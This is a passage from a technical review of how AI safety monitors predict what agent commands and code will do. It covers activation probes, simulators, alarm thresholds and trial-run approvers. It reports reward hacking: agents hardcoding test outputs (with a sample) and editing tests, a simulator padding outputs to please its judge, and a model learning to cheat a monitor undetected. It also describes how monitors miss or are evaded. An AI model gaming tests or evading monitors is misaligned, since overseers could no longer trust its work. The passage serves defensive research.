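When CWM applied just one of these string functions, it was right 95.3% of the time. If it were equally accurate on each of five nested calls, it would still get the final result right 79% of the time. The failures must therefore be related to the strings that the earlier calls produce.

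Nesting itself is evidently not the obstacle once the model writes down each intermediate result. In a single forward pass, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got most answers wrong at a depth of three. But the tests don't show that tokens cause the string errors, because string length alone could explain part of the decline. Some of the string functions repeat the whole string or put a separator between all its characters, so the strings can get longer with every call, while the other functions do things like double a number or add one item to a list. Rahmani also rewrote the failed programs to show more intermediate values and to carry out some string operations one character at a time, but this raised accuracy on five nested calls only from 25% to 28%.

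The last test uses the permutation task in code. Each line reassigns five variables at once, as in `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`, and the model has to give the final values after up to 128 lines. CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. It usually failed by writing down a line that did not come next in the program, rather than by miscalculating a value, and every state after that line was wrong.

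When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and let CWM predict only the values, CWM was still right 90% of the time after 128 lines, or about one error in 1,200 steps. This fits the theory that a model of fixed depth can handle long sequences if it writes out each state. Where the code has no branches or loops, ordinary software could supply the next line, which would remove the main source of error in this test.

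### Jumping to a breakpoint

Programmers usually use a debugger rather than read a whole trace. A debugger runs the program up to a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and shows the variables there. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained CWM further to respond to commands as a debugger does. They made the training examples from recorded traces by choosing commands at random and leaving out the rows that each command would skip. If the program never reaches the breakpoint, the model should instead predict whether the run ends normally, ends with an error, or never ends.

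| Method | CRUXEval outputs correct (%) |
|---|---|
| CWM, skipping to the return value in its trace format | 58.1 |
| CWM, answering directly | 66.6 |
| Neural debugger, jumping to the end of the function | 77.9 |
| Neural debugger, jumping to a breakpoint on the return line | 83.2 |
| CWM, writing the full trace | 87.7 |
| CWM, reasoning in English | 94.3 |

On these short functions, training on jumps recovers most of the accuracy CWM gains from writing every row of the trace. The breakpoint version probably does better because its command includes the text of the return line. Reasoning in English is still the most accurate method, but it takes 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a full trace.

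A jump leaves no intermediate text, so the model has to simulate the skipped lines within the forward passes that produce the answer, or find a shortcut. Accuracy fell as the jumps skipped more of the run. Most errors were in the values of variables, and the model predicted more reliably which line it would reach. The permutation test showed a different pattern, but its 128 nearly identical lines make it unusually easy to lose track of the current line.

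A reviewer checking a script could set a breakpoint on the line that deletes a directory and ask the model what the path would be at that point. The model would predict either a path or that the line never runs. Beck and colleagues did not test this use, and if the path is in a configuration file the model hasn't seen, the model could only guess.

### Simulating a terminal

Agents do much of their work in a terminal, where the relevant state includes files, installed packages and running processes. The models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* predict what will appear on the screen from a description of the machine, the commands and outputs so far, and the next command. In one example, the command fetches data from a local web server and passes it to a Python tool. To predict the output, the model has to infer that the server never started because Node.js is missing, that the fetch will fail silently,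 and that the Python tool will then report an error about its empty input.

GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real output and gives it one to five points each for format, facts, consistency, realism and overall quality. The average is rescaled to a maximum of 100, so scores are grades, not percentages of correct predictions. On terminal tasks, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 57.7, compared with 55.3 for the model it was built from. Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, scored 59.2. Two other judge models ranked the simulators almost identically but differed in strictness.

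The grading rules are also lenient about files that existed before the session. Their contents only have to be plausible, while calculations and the contents of known files must match exactly. This is reasonable for a practice environment, but it matters for monitoring. In the earlier `make clean` example, a simulator that hadn't seen the Makefile could invent a harmless recipe and still get a good grade, even if the real recipe deletes the source code.

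Training against a judge also taught the model to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, because they raised its score. The team countered this with automatic checks and stricter instructions for the judge. A monitor built on a simulator that adds such phrases would tend to approve commands it should stop.

Terminal commands can also have effects that their output doesn't show. Deleting `report.txt` prints nothing, but a later attempt to read the file must fail. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Trace2Env, a simulator that keeps a separate record of such changes. For each command, an existing language model looks up what it needs in this record and in a reference work compiled from past sessions. The model then proposes an output and a list of changes, which ordinary software checks before saving. With gpt-5.6-sol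 as the model, the terminal grade was 65.4, compared with 55.8 for plain prompting.

They also tested whether success in a simulation carries over to the real environment. An agent played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, inside each simulator, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real game:

| Simulator | Tasks solved in the simulation (%) | Tasks solved on replay (%) |
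|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 97 | 3 |
| Trace2Env | 88 | 85 |

In one run, the prompted simulator accepted a `put` command that the real game doesn't support. Everything it wrote afterwards was consistent with an object having moved, but in the real game the object would have stayed where it was. The prompted simulator was the worse one, but checking only for coherence would not have shown this. Long and colleagues ran this replay test on two text games but not on terminals, so we don't know how often simulated terminal sessions go wrong in the same way.

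### Predicting machine-learning runs

Simulation is most attractive when the real run is slow. Programs that train machine-learning models can take hours, and an agent that improves such programs has to run many of them. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on the logs of 497,056 such runs. Their model takes the program, the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit, and predicts the type of error (if any), the terminal output and the validation score. This score measures how well the model trained by the program does on data reserved for testing.

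| Correct predictions on 1,700 new programs | MLE-World (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal output | 77.9 | 41.1 |
| Type of error, or none | 86.4 | 57.2 |
| Validation score, within 5% | 78.1 | 18.6 |

A language model judged whether the terminal outputs matched and agreed with human labels 96.7% of the time. The programs were new, but their 17 tasks also appear in the training data. A rule that ignores the program and uses only past results for the task gets 55.2% of the validation scores right, so knowing the task helps a great deal. On three tasks outside its training data, MLE-World predicted 53.3% of the terminal outputs correctly, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek's model when allowed to reason first.

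Each MLE-World prediction also has a confidence score, which is the probability of its first token, the one that names the type of error or "none". When Ko and colleagues sorted the 1,700 programs into five groups by confidence, accuracy rose with confidence for all three kinds of prediction. They then let agents skip most real runs for which confidence was high. This cut execution time by 30% to 40%, and the agents' final results stayed about as good. In a separate test, skipping runs by confidence used 19% less execution time than skipping them at random, with similar final results.

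The score measures only the model's confidence in the type of error. The model gets the type wrong for 13.6% of programs and the terminal output wrong for 22.1%, so for at least 8.5% it predicts the right type but the wrong output. This would matter more for a monitor, because a command that deletes the wrong directory usually finishes without an error, and the model could correctly predict "none" with certainty without having predicted the damage.

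### Predictions that a real run can check

Each row of a written trace contains a specific prediction, such as that `total` is 2 when the loop in the first example begins its third pass. Python has a built-in function that records the true values during a run, so a program can check the whole trace and find the first wrong row. A trace names every local variable, whereas a linear probe reads only the property its developer chose and collected labels for. A second model can also write the trace without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the code.

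A trace's claim about `total` is right or wrong regardless of whether the trace reflects how the simulating model arrived at its answer. That question matters to researchers who want to explain the model, but not for monitoring. A monitor's operator could run harmless programs from the same repository and compare the traces with the real runs to learn which predictions to distrust. For CWM, these would include predictions about long strings and long stretches of similar lines.

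Without running the code, though, readers can't tell from the text of the trace which rows are wrong. Writing the trace also takes time, often more than writing the code did, whereas the hidden states of the model that wrote the code already exist when it finishes.

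## Monitors that read the writing model's activations

Activation monitors read the hidden states that the writing model has already computed. Researchers first used probes to study what models represent and later adapted them into safety monitors. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, these monitors often detect problems earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text.

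The most detailed test on code is HACKTRACE, a reward-hacking detector by Jiang and colleagues. It detects cheating very accurately, but it is harder to tell whether it does so by predicting what the code will do or by detecting what the agent has already written.

### From hidden states to an alarm

An activation monitor has to turn thousands of numbers per token into one decision. HACKTRACE's main version reads layers 18 and 24 of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. For each token *i* in the agent's final turn, it joins the two hidden states into one vector, rescales it (LN, for layer normalization) and applies learned weights *w* and a constant *b*:

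$$u_i = w^\top \text{LN}([h_{18}[i];\, h_{24}[i]]) + b$$

After *t* tokens, the score of the turn is the average of the eight highest token scores so far:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i \in I(t)} u_i$$

Here *I*(*t*) is the set of those eight tokens. The alarm goes off when *S*(*t*) passes a threshold. The score never falls as the turn goes on, because a new token either enters the top eight or changes nothing.

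Jiang and colleagues adapted this method, called MultiMax, from the Gemini study. It keeps the scores of a few revealing tokens from being diluted by the rest of a long turn. Suppose a turn has 600 tokens, of which eight score 6 and the rest score −2. Its MultiMax score is 6, compared with −2 for a turn without such tokens. A plain average would give the two turns −1.9 and −2. In practice the choice mattered less than this example suggests. A version that averages over all tokens reached an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.987 for MultiMax.

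### Cheating on programming tests

The agent in this study, Qwen3-8B, solves programming-contest problems. It writes `solution.py`, a script called `test.py` checks the solution on a few examples, and the agent gets up to three turns. In one variant it may also edit `test.py`. In the other the tests are read-only, so it can cheat only through its solution. If a problem asks for the factorial of a number and the visible test uses 5, a cheating solution could look like this:

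```python
n = input()
if n == "5":
    print("120")  # expected output of the test case
```

The prompts told the agent to pass the tests by any means necessary, and the read-only prompt added that recognizing the example inputs would count as success, so the agent had no reason to hide what it was doing. Without these instructions, the share of read-only runs in which it took shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9%. When it could edit the tests, it still edited them or cheated in some other way in about a fifth of runs, even without the instructions.

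The dataset contains 173,561 runs. GPT-5.4 judged most of them from the final files and the visible and hidden test results, and a rule labelled the rest as honest. A human annotator, who used a language model to help read the code, agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305.

Some problems invite cheating more than others, so Jiang and colleagues compare runs only with other runs on the same problem. This is the control that many studies of correctness probes lack. They calculate a separate AUC for each of 239 test problems, none of which appeared in the training data, and average the results:

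| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static features of the finished files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations (MultiMax) | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and static features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The static detector uses 22 features, such as how many test cases the agent removed and how many expected outputs appear in the solution. It does about as well as the activations without access to the model's internals, and the difference of 0.002 is well within the margin of error. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, was tested only with editable tests. On that model, the static features scored 0.995 and the activations 0.920, while checking only whether the test file had changed scored 0.942.

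Activations are more useful when combined with static features. With a single threshold that produces 1% false alarms, the combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts, compared with 92% for activations alone and 75% for static features alone. A monitor may not recognize a kind of cheating that was missing from its training data. One version of the activation detector, trained only on runs with editable tests, still scored 0.959 on read-only tests, but some other versions fell to between 0.59 and 0.79.

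### Foresight or visible style?

Static features require finished files, whereas HACKTRACE can score a turn that the agent is still writing:

| Share of final turn written | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.995 |

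Jiang and colleagues did not measure when each shortcut begins, so an AUC of 0.949 with a quarter of the turn still to come may not be an early warning. A solution that prints stored answers may well contain some of them by that point. With read-only tests, the AUC rises from a little above chance to nearly perfect as the agent writes the code, as we would expect if the detector mostly recognizes shortcuts that are already written. The AUC of 0.887 for editable tests, after at most 60 tokens, is more surprising, but earlier turns stay in the context, so the agent may already have rewritten the tests by then.

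The code alone often reveals cheating. In the read-only test set, 93% of cheating solutions include a comment naming the shortcut. A detector with only seven features, most of which check for the visible inputs and outputs in the code, scored 0.983 on read-only runs that passed the visible tests.

The researchers also tested a version of the activation detector on 2,132 solutions, from later training runs, that contained no words from a list including "hardcode", "expected" and "test case". It still scored 0.980, so it doesn't depend on those words. But it could be recognizing the form of the code, such as a comparison with a fixed input followed by a fixed output.

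*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that use tools. Some monitors are trained on runs with and without an attack, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and end up detecting the attack rather than the agent's response to it. When researchers retrained the same kinds of probe to detect whether the agent commits to the harmful action, the probes scored 0.85 before the action took place. A text classifier trained on the same comparison did equally well.

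*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a formal result that explains why text can do as well as activations. A model's hidden states are a fixed function of the text it has processed, so they contain no information about the outcome that is not already in that text. A sufficiently capable text monitor that sees all of the text could therefore match any probe. The advantage of activations is practical, because the writing model has already processed the text and a small probe can use the result. HACKTRACE's activation score takes about 3 milliseconds per turn, while the agent needs about 25 milliseconds to write a single token.

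### Predicting whether a shortcut will work

The HACKTRACE data also allow a test closer to predicting execution. An agent may delete one failing test and still fail another. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained some detectors to recognize that the agent *tried* a shortcut, and others to recognize that the shortcut *worked*, meaning that the solution passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. A detector that predicts success before the tests run needs information about what the tests will do.

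The next table gives the AUC on editable tests. In the last row, a probe reads Qwen3-8B's hidden state after the model re-reads only the finished files, followed by a question about whether it responded truthfully.

| Detector | Attempts | Successes | Trained on successes, scored on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (MultiMax) | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.650 |
| Activations (sum of 88 linear probes) | 0.962 | 0.987 | 0.303 |
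| Static features | 0.991 | 0.833 | 0.246 |
| Re-reading the finished files | 0.990 | 0.882 | 0.149 |

The last column gives results for a monitor trained to detect only successful cheating. Its training data label failed attempts as negative, so it tends to rank them below honest work. Someone who wants to detect cheating should therefore label all attempts as positive, including those that fail.

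The column for successes is more relevant to whether models anticipate execution. In that column, the activations clearly outperform the static features, which is the study's best evidence that hidden states carry information about what will happen when the tests run. However, this result is based on only 333 successful shortcuts, 80% of them on three problems.

As in the look-ahead study, test results already in the conversation offer a simpler explanation. If the second attempt failed on one test case and the third attempt removes that case, the feedback already suggests that the tests will pass. A probe that re-read the full conversation scored 0.974, compared with 0.882 for the one that re-read only the files, so most of the activations' advantage seems to come from the conversation and not from anything specific to the moment of writing.

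The researchers also trained probes to predict whether the visible tests would pass. The AUC was 0.98 from the hidden states during writing and 0.71 from re-reading the files. Feedback or the number of turns could explain much of this difference. A run apparently ends once the tests pass, so any run that stops early must have passed. The number of turns does not explain the results for successful shortcuts, because the activation detectors still scored 0.965 and 0.977 when the researchers compared only runs that ended on the same turn. A cleaner test would use only first turns, before the agent has received any feedback.

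### A monitor built from sparse autoencoders

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (March 2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao instead labelled tokens by which variant of a model wrote them. They trained two variants each of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. Sparse autoencoders convert the hidden states of the last four layers into features, and a classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the hacking variant wrote each token. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens and layers and raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.5.

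The researchers then tested the monitor on further variants, trained on data containing 5% to 90% reward hacking. Its F1 scores, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers GPT-4o judged to be hacks. If it were 90%, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.95.

When the models reasoned in text first, the signal in Llama was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, the timing depended on how much reward hacking the training data contained. A monitor that checked only the first part of the reasoning would therefore work better on Llama than on Qwen.

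The labels are the main weakness because they record which variant wrote a text, not what the text does. Two models trained on different data differ in style, length and vocabulary, and the classifier may be detecting any of these. HACKTRACE avoids this problem by labelling individual runs of one model. The tasks in the sparse-autoencoder study were also not specific to programming, so the study provides little evidence about whether hidden states predict what code will do.

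### Choosing an alarm threshold

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. Gao trained monitors for several tasks and chose thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%, using data separate from the test set:

| What the monitor predicts | AUC | Cases caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64 |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72 |
| Whether an agent will obey an attacker's instruction | 0.922 | 0 |

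The first two monitors combine activations with features of the text. The last uses only the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent that has just received a tool result containing the attacker's instruction. At the chosen threshold, this monitor detected none of 38 cases.

A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can catch no harmful cases when at most 5% false alarms are allowed. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 92% score below every harmful case. The AUC is then exactly 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless cases has to lie above all the harmful ones.

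Gao's result also depends on what counts as one case. The AUC of 0.922 compares single attempts, while the threshold applies to groups of ten attempts at the same task. If each harmless attempt has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

For ten attempts this is 40%, so the threshold for a single attempt has to be much stricter.

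Coding agents face the same problem within a single run. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, tests monitors that look for hidden side tasks after every tool call. If such a monitor had a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one alarm in 41% of harmless runs of 52 steps, the median length in the study of agents' look-ahead. Errors in the same run are probably related, which would lower this figure, but the rate per step would still understate how often the monitor interrupts harmless work.

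Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. If the operator sets it at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α is at most (1 − α)^*m*. With α set to 5%, the operator needs at least 59 cases to bring this bound below 5%. Gao had only 23 harmless cases for a fourth task, which involved web agents, and therefore set no threshold.

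Even with enough data, a monitor can raise more false alarms than intended when the tasks change. In the experiment with attackers' instructions, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on the test tasks. Similarly, at the threshold that gave 1% false alarms in the main test, HACKTRACE's activation detector flagged 3% of honest runs after the researchers removed the phrase "by any means necessary" from the editable-test prompt.

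A change in conditions can also weaken the ranking itself. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari (2026) trained probes on harmless tool use. In one adversarial condition with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probes were worse at predicting incorrect tool use than three simple measures of the model's uncertainty.

Activation monitors improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two of the four tasks, so Gao does not conclude that they fail in general. The study of attackers' instructions was also small, with one 7-billion-parameter agent and one type of attack. Its results are still a good reason to ask for the share of cases caught at a stated false-alarm rate, measured per run, before relying on a monitor with a high AUC.

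### Training a model against the monitor

A developer can also use a monitor's score to discourage cheating during training. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R - \lambda\psi$$

where *R* is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is HACKTRACE's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions were cheats. With λ at 2 or 10, this share fell to 1–5%, while honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. Not all of these solved the problem, since only 16–17% of all attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests, up from 3–6% without a penalty.

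With λ at 0.5, 81% of passing solutions still cheated. At this strength, a cheat that passes earns at least 0.5 even when the detector is certain, more than an honest failure earns. The penalty therefore has to outweigh the reward for passing, however accurate the detector is. In one setting, longer training with a strong penalty kept cheating below 1% of passing solutions but also reduced honest passes, from about 31% of attempts in the first 120 steps to 20% in steps 260 to 360.

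A model trained against a monitor can also learn to cheat without the monitor detecting it, as happened with a text-based detector in the same study.

### Insecure code before it exists

Security flaws are a more practical test of foresight, because the code may work normally until someone attacks it. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) tested whether code stayed secure after tiny changes to the programming prompt. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder 33B to omit a check that keeps an archive from writing files outside its destination folder.

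The researchers then trained probes to predict, from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, whether the code the model was about to write would be both working and secure. The probes did better on flaws that come from failing to check or clean an input (mean AUC 0.753) than on flaws that come from a single unsafe setting, such as a weak encryption method (0.674). Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the overall shape of a function is determined early, but individual settings are determined only when the model reaches them. If so, a monitor that reads the prompt's last token will tend to miss harmful details that are determined later.

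Each probe was trained and tested on variants of the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain these scores, but the study also doesn't show whether a probe would work on a new task. The label combines insecure code with code that doesn't work, and probes that predicted only whether the code worked showed the same pattern, so the signal may have little to do with security.

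Many widely used agents don't give outsiders access to their hidden states, but a company can have an open model read the finished code and probe that model instead. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) tested this with five open models on 147 real Python vulnerabilities of types absent from the probes' training. The probes scored the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They did better than the models' own answers, although their advantage over the best prompts was often not statistically significant.

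*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) gives the reading model more context, including a description of the parts of the project that an attacker could reach. On C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable, its best single-model version classified 60.0% correctly and took about one second per function. A much slower method that lets the same model reason over several calls scored 59.2%. The probe is only a rough filter, since it flags about 60% of vulnerable functions and 40% of safe ones. If vulnerable functions were rare, nearly all of its alarms would be false.

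### Describing activations in words

Several groups have trained language models to describe hidden states in ordinary language. Unlike a probe for one chosen property, such a description might reveal an effect nobody thought to look for.

One version, the activation oracle, is a copy of the model under study with additional training. It takes the original model's hidden states and a question as input, and it answers in text. A reviewer could, in principle, ask which files a command is about to change. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles with further training can miss particular concepts, so the reviewer could not rely on an answer that mentions no danger.

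Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a hidden state without being asked a question about it. One model writes the description, a second tries to reconstruct the hidden state from it, and the two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions are readable and informative, but they also contain false claims about the text the original model was given, and these don't become rarer with training. The earlier translation of Claude Haiku 4.5's hidden state, which named the wrong type of error, may be a similar case.

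In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether such descriptions help auditors find out what information a model has, whether a hint misled it and whether it made something up. They improved the results by using several layers and token positions, and also reduced the number of false claims. Results on all of their tests improved early in training, but some got worse as training continued. None of the tests involved predicting what a program or command will do, so it remains unclear whether such descriptions can warn about side effects.

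### Decoding a specific side effect

No published experiment appears to have decoded a specific future side effect, such as the name of a file that a command will delete, from the hidden states of the model that wrote the command. The closest work, *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), describes probes for agents that repair computer networks. The probes read an agent's hidden states over the tokens of a planned command and predict, before the command runs, whether the network will move closer to a working state or further from it over the next few steps. They predict overall progress or harm but don't identify what will change.

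The missing experiment could use the earlier `make clean` example. The agent would always propose the same command, but the recipe in the Makefile would delete `build/` in half of the workspaces and `src/` in the other half. To keep a probe from simply finding the name in the recipe, the recipe could be `rm -rf $(OUT)`, with `OUT` set through a chain of other variables. Both names should appear in every Makefile, whichever one the chain leads to. If a probe could then identify the directory before the command ran, the model would have at least partly followed the chain. Comparing the probe with a text classifier given the same transcript would show whether reading the activations had any practical advantage.

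The probe should fail if the agent never opened the Makefile, and this limit matters in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports on 11 tasks in which routine commands had destructive side effects, some hidden in Makefiles or compiled programs. None of the agents reliably prevented the damage without a system that showed them the changes afterwards.

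## Predicting a command's effects compared with a trial run

In the earlier Makefile example, `make clean && make` deletes only `build/` in one workspace but deletes the source code and its version history in another. An approver that reads only the command, however capable, is equally likely to block it in both. *Cordon* (2026) describes a general limit of this kind for systems that control an agent's side effects. Such a system can't reliably tell a harmful history from a valid one if the two look identical in everything it observes.

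An approver needs more information to do better. It can get a prediction from a model that has read the Makefile, or run the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and look at the result.

### Approvers that read the command

The fastest approvers apply fixed rules. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built one that first undoes simple disguises, such as encoded text, and then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. These rate its structure, the kind of action, the paths it touches and its match with known dangerous patterns. CARE adds them up with fixed weights:

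$$\text{score} = w_1 s_{\text{action}} + w_2 s_{\text{path}} + w_3 s_{\text{pattern}} + w_4 s_{\text{structure}}$$

Reading a system file gets a low path score, while adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which runs at every login, gets a high one. CARE allows commands with a low total and blocks those with a high one. If the total is in between, it blocks the command when one kind of evidence is strong enough on its own and otherwise sends the command to a language model. In a test on 549 commands, it used the model only 23 times and took 2.3 milliseconds per command on average. It caught 75.9% of the dangerous commands and blocked 0.91% of the safe ones. But CARE doesn't read the files a command uses, so `make clean` gets the same score in both workspaces.

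Claude Code's auto mode relies on a language model for most of these decisions. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default on several plans in August. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the project, and a classifier reviews the rest, including most shell commands. The classifier's quick first stage leans towards blocking, and its second stage reasons in text about whatever the first one flags. Together the stages blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. They missed 17% of the real actions they should have blocked, but that sample contained only 52 actions.

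The classifier doesn't receive tool outputs, which can contain hostile instructions, or the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can still examine the script because it was part of a tool call. A Makefile that was already in the project reaches the agent as a tool output, so the classifier doesn't receive it.

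However, more information about effects wouldn't prevent most of the misses Anthropic examined, because in those cases the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now receives the repository's current status before commands such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard unsaved work. The same post describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The danger was visible in the text of each command, so we can infer little from the result about harm hidden in a Makefile.

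### A monitor that predicts consequences

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents an effect-predicting monitor for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. The monitor reads a description of the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. A language model then predicts what the next screen will show and how the action will affect the task later. In one example, an agent changes the system's version of Python to get a project running, which works at first but breaks other programs that depend on the old version.

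The model also lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its action and its plan.

On OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies from 87.0% to 99.0%. On WASP, which tests whether web agents resist malicious instructions in web pages, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. A competing monitor that checks actions against policies without predicting their consequences reached 93.0% on OS-Harm and 92.9% on WASP. SafePred flagged 4.5% of safe steps when it judged single steps from WASP. The agents also completed more tasks with SafePred than without it.

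The evidence that long-term prediction helps is thin. The published percentages imply that OS-Harm has 44 tasks with long-term risks, and that the unguarded agent broke a policy in only three of them. It broke one in none of them with SafePred, and in three when SafePred's long-term prediction was switched off. Chen and colleagues list a completion rate of 35.0% for SafePred on these tasks, but this is its rate on all of OS-Harm. Their other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks with SafePred, one more than without it. The study also doesn't compare the predictions with what the actions would have done.

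### Caper: run first, then decide

Caper, the trial-run system Wu and colleagues built, runs a command but withholds its output from the agent until the approver has decided. During the run, it records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the resulting state, so the command runs only once. If the approver blocks it, Caper undoes the changes and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer.

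A single command can produce tens of kilobytes of system calls, most of them routine. Caper reduces these to an effects report with a target size of 4 kilobytes. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, visible output and reads of protected files. For small text files, it shows which lines changed. For output and connections, it also lists the files the same process had already read, which can reveal a leak.

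In one task, the agent ran a script called `check-deps.py`, supposedly to check the project's dependencies. The trace took up 165 kilobytes and the report 3.4, with these main entries:

| Effect | What Caper observed |
|---|---|
| Protected file read | `.env`, which holds credentials |
| Output | 165 bytes, written after the script had read `.env` |
| Network | Attempts to reach three addresses, which the sandbox stopped |
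| Lasting file changes | None |

The approver is a language model, gpt-5.6-luna, which receives the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It must decide whether the command's effects fall within what the user asked for. Its instructions also tell it to look for changes that will take effect later, consider how uncertain the evidence is, and not treat the absence of an observed effect as proof of safety. It blocked this command because checking dependencies doesn't require credentials.

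### Harmful tasks and their harmless twins

To test whether approvers can tell harmful commands from harmless ones that look the same, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code is in a script, in a second script behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program whose source is missing. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool does only its job, so blocking the twin's command is always a false block.

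The next table compares how often each approver stopped the harmful command and how often it stopped the same command in the twin. The last column gives the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm.

| Approver | Harmful command stopped (%) | Twin's command stopped (%) | Tasks ending in harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 71.6 |
| CARE | 2.0 | 2.0 | 69.6 |
| Claude Code auto mode | 3.9 | 3.9 | 62.7 |
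| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 14.7 | 15.7 | 62.7 |
| TS-Guard | 8.8 | 8.8 | 94.1 |
| Caper | 84.3 | 1.0 | 7.8 |

The four approvers that read text stopped both versions at almost the same rate, as we would expect if their input hardly differed. These results don't describe auto mode exactly as Anthropic ships it, because the researchers used gpt-5.6-luna as its classifier and another company's model as the agent. But with the same agent and approver model, replacing the built-in classifier with Caper reduced the share of tasks ending in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

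Even without an approver, 28.4% of the tasks ended without harm, so the agent sometimes avoided the danger itself. Outcomes were worse with TS-Guard, a model that assesses tool calls, than with no approver. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of all commands but few of the harmful ones. Its blocks may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before running them.

Who approves a change matters, as well as what information the approver has. With YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its own file changes after each command, 35.3% of tasks still ended in harm. The agent never undid anything in 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm, compared with 3 of the 66 runs in which it undid a change.

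These tasks suit a trial run unusually well, because the harm is always a missing or altered file. SABER, a benchmark with 682 shell tasks, covers a wider range of harm, including leaked credentials, weakened security settings and deleted data. On SABER, Caper reduced the share of tasks ending in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, while the best competing system reduced it to 14.8%. But the agent also completed fewer tasks safely, 48.6% with Caper compared with 57.4% without approval, and it more often stopped or asked the user for input.

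### Predicted and observed effects

Wu and colleagues then changed only what information the approver received. In one version, it received just the conversation and the command. In another, it also received a prediction of the command's effects from gpt-5.6-luna, which had read the command and the files it referenced, directly or indirectly. The predictor could follow references three levels deep and read up to 16 files, but could not read compiled programs.

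| What the approver receives | Dangerous tasks ending in harm (%) | Harmless twins blocked (%) |
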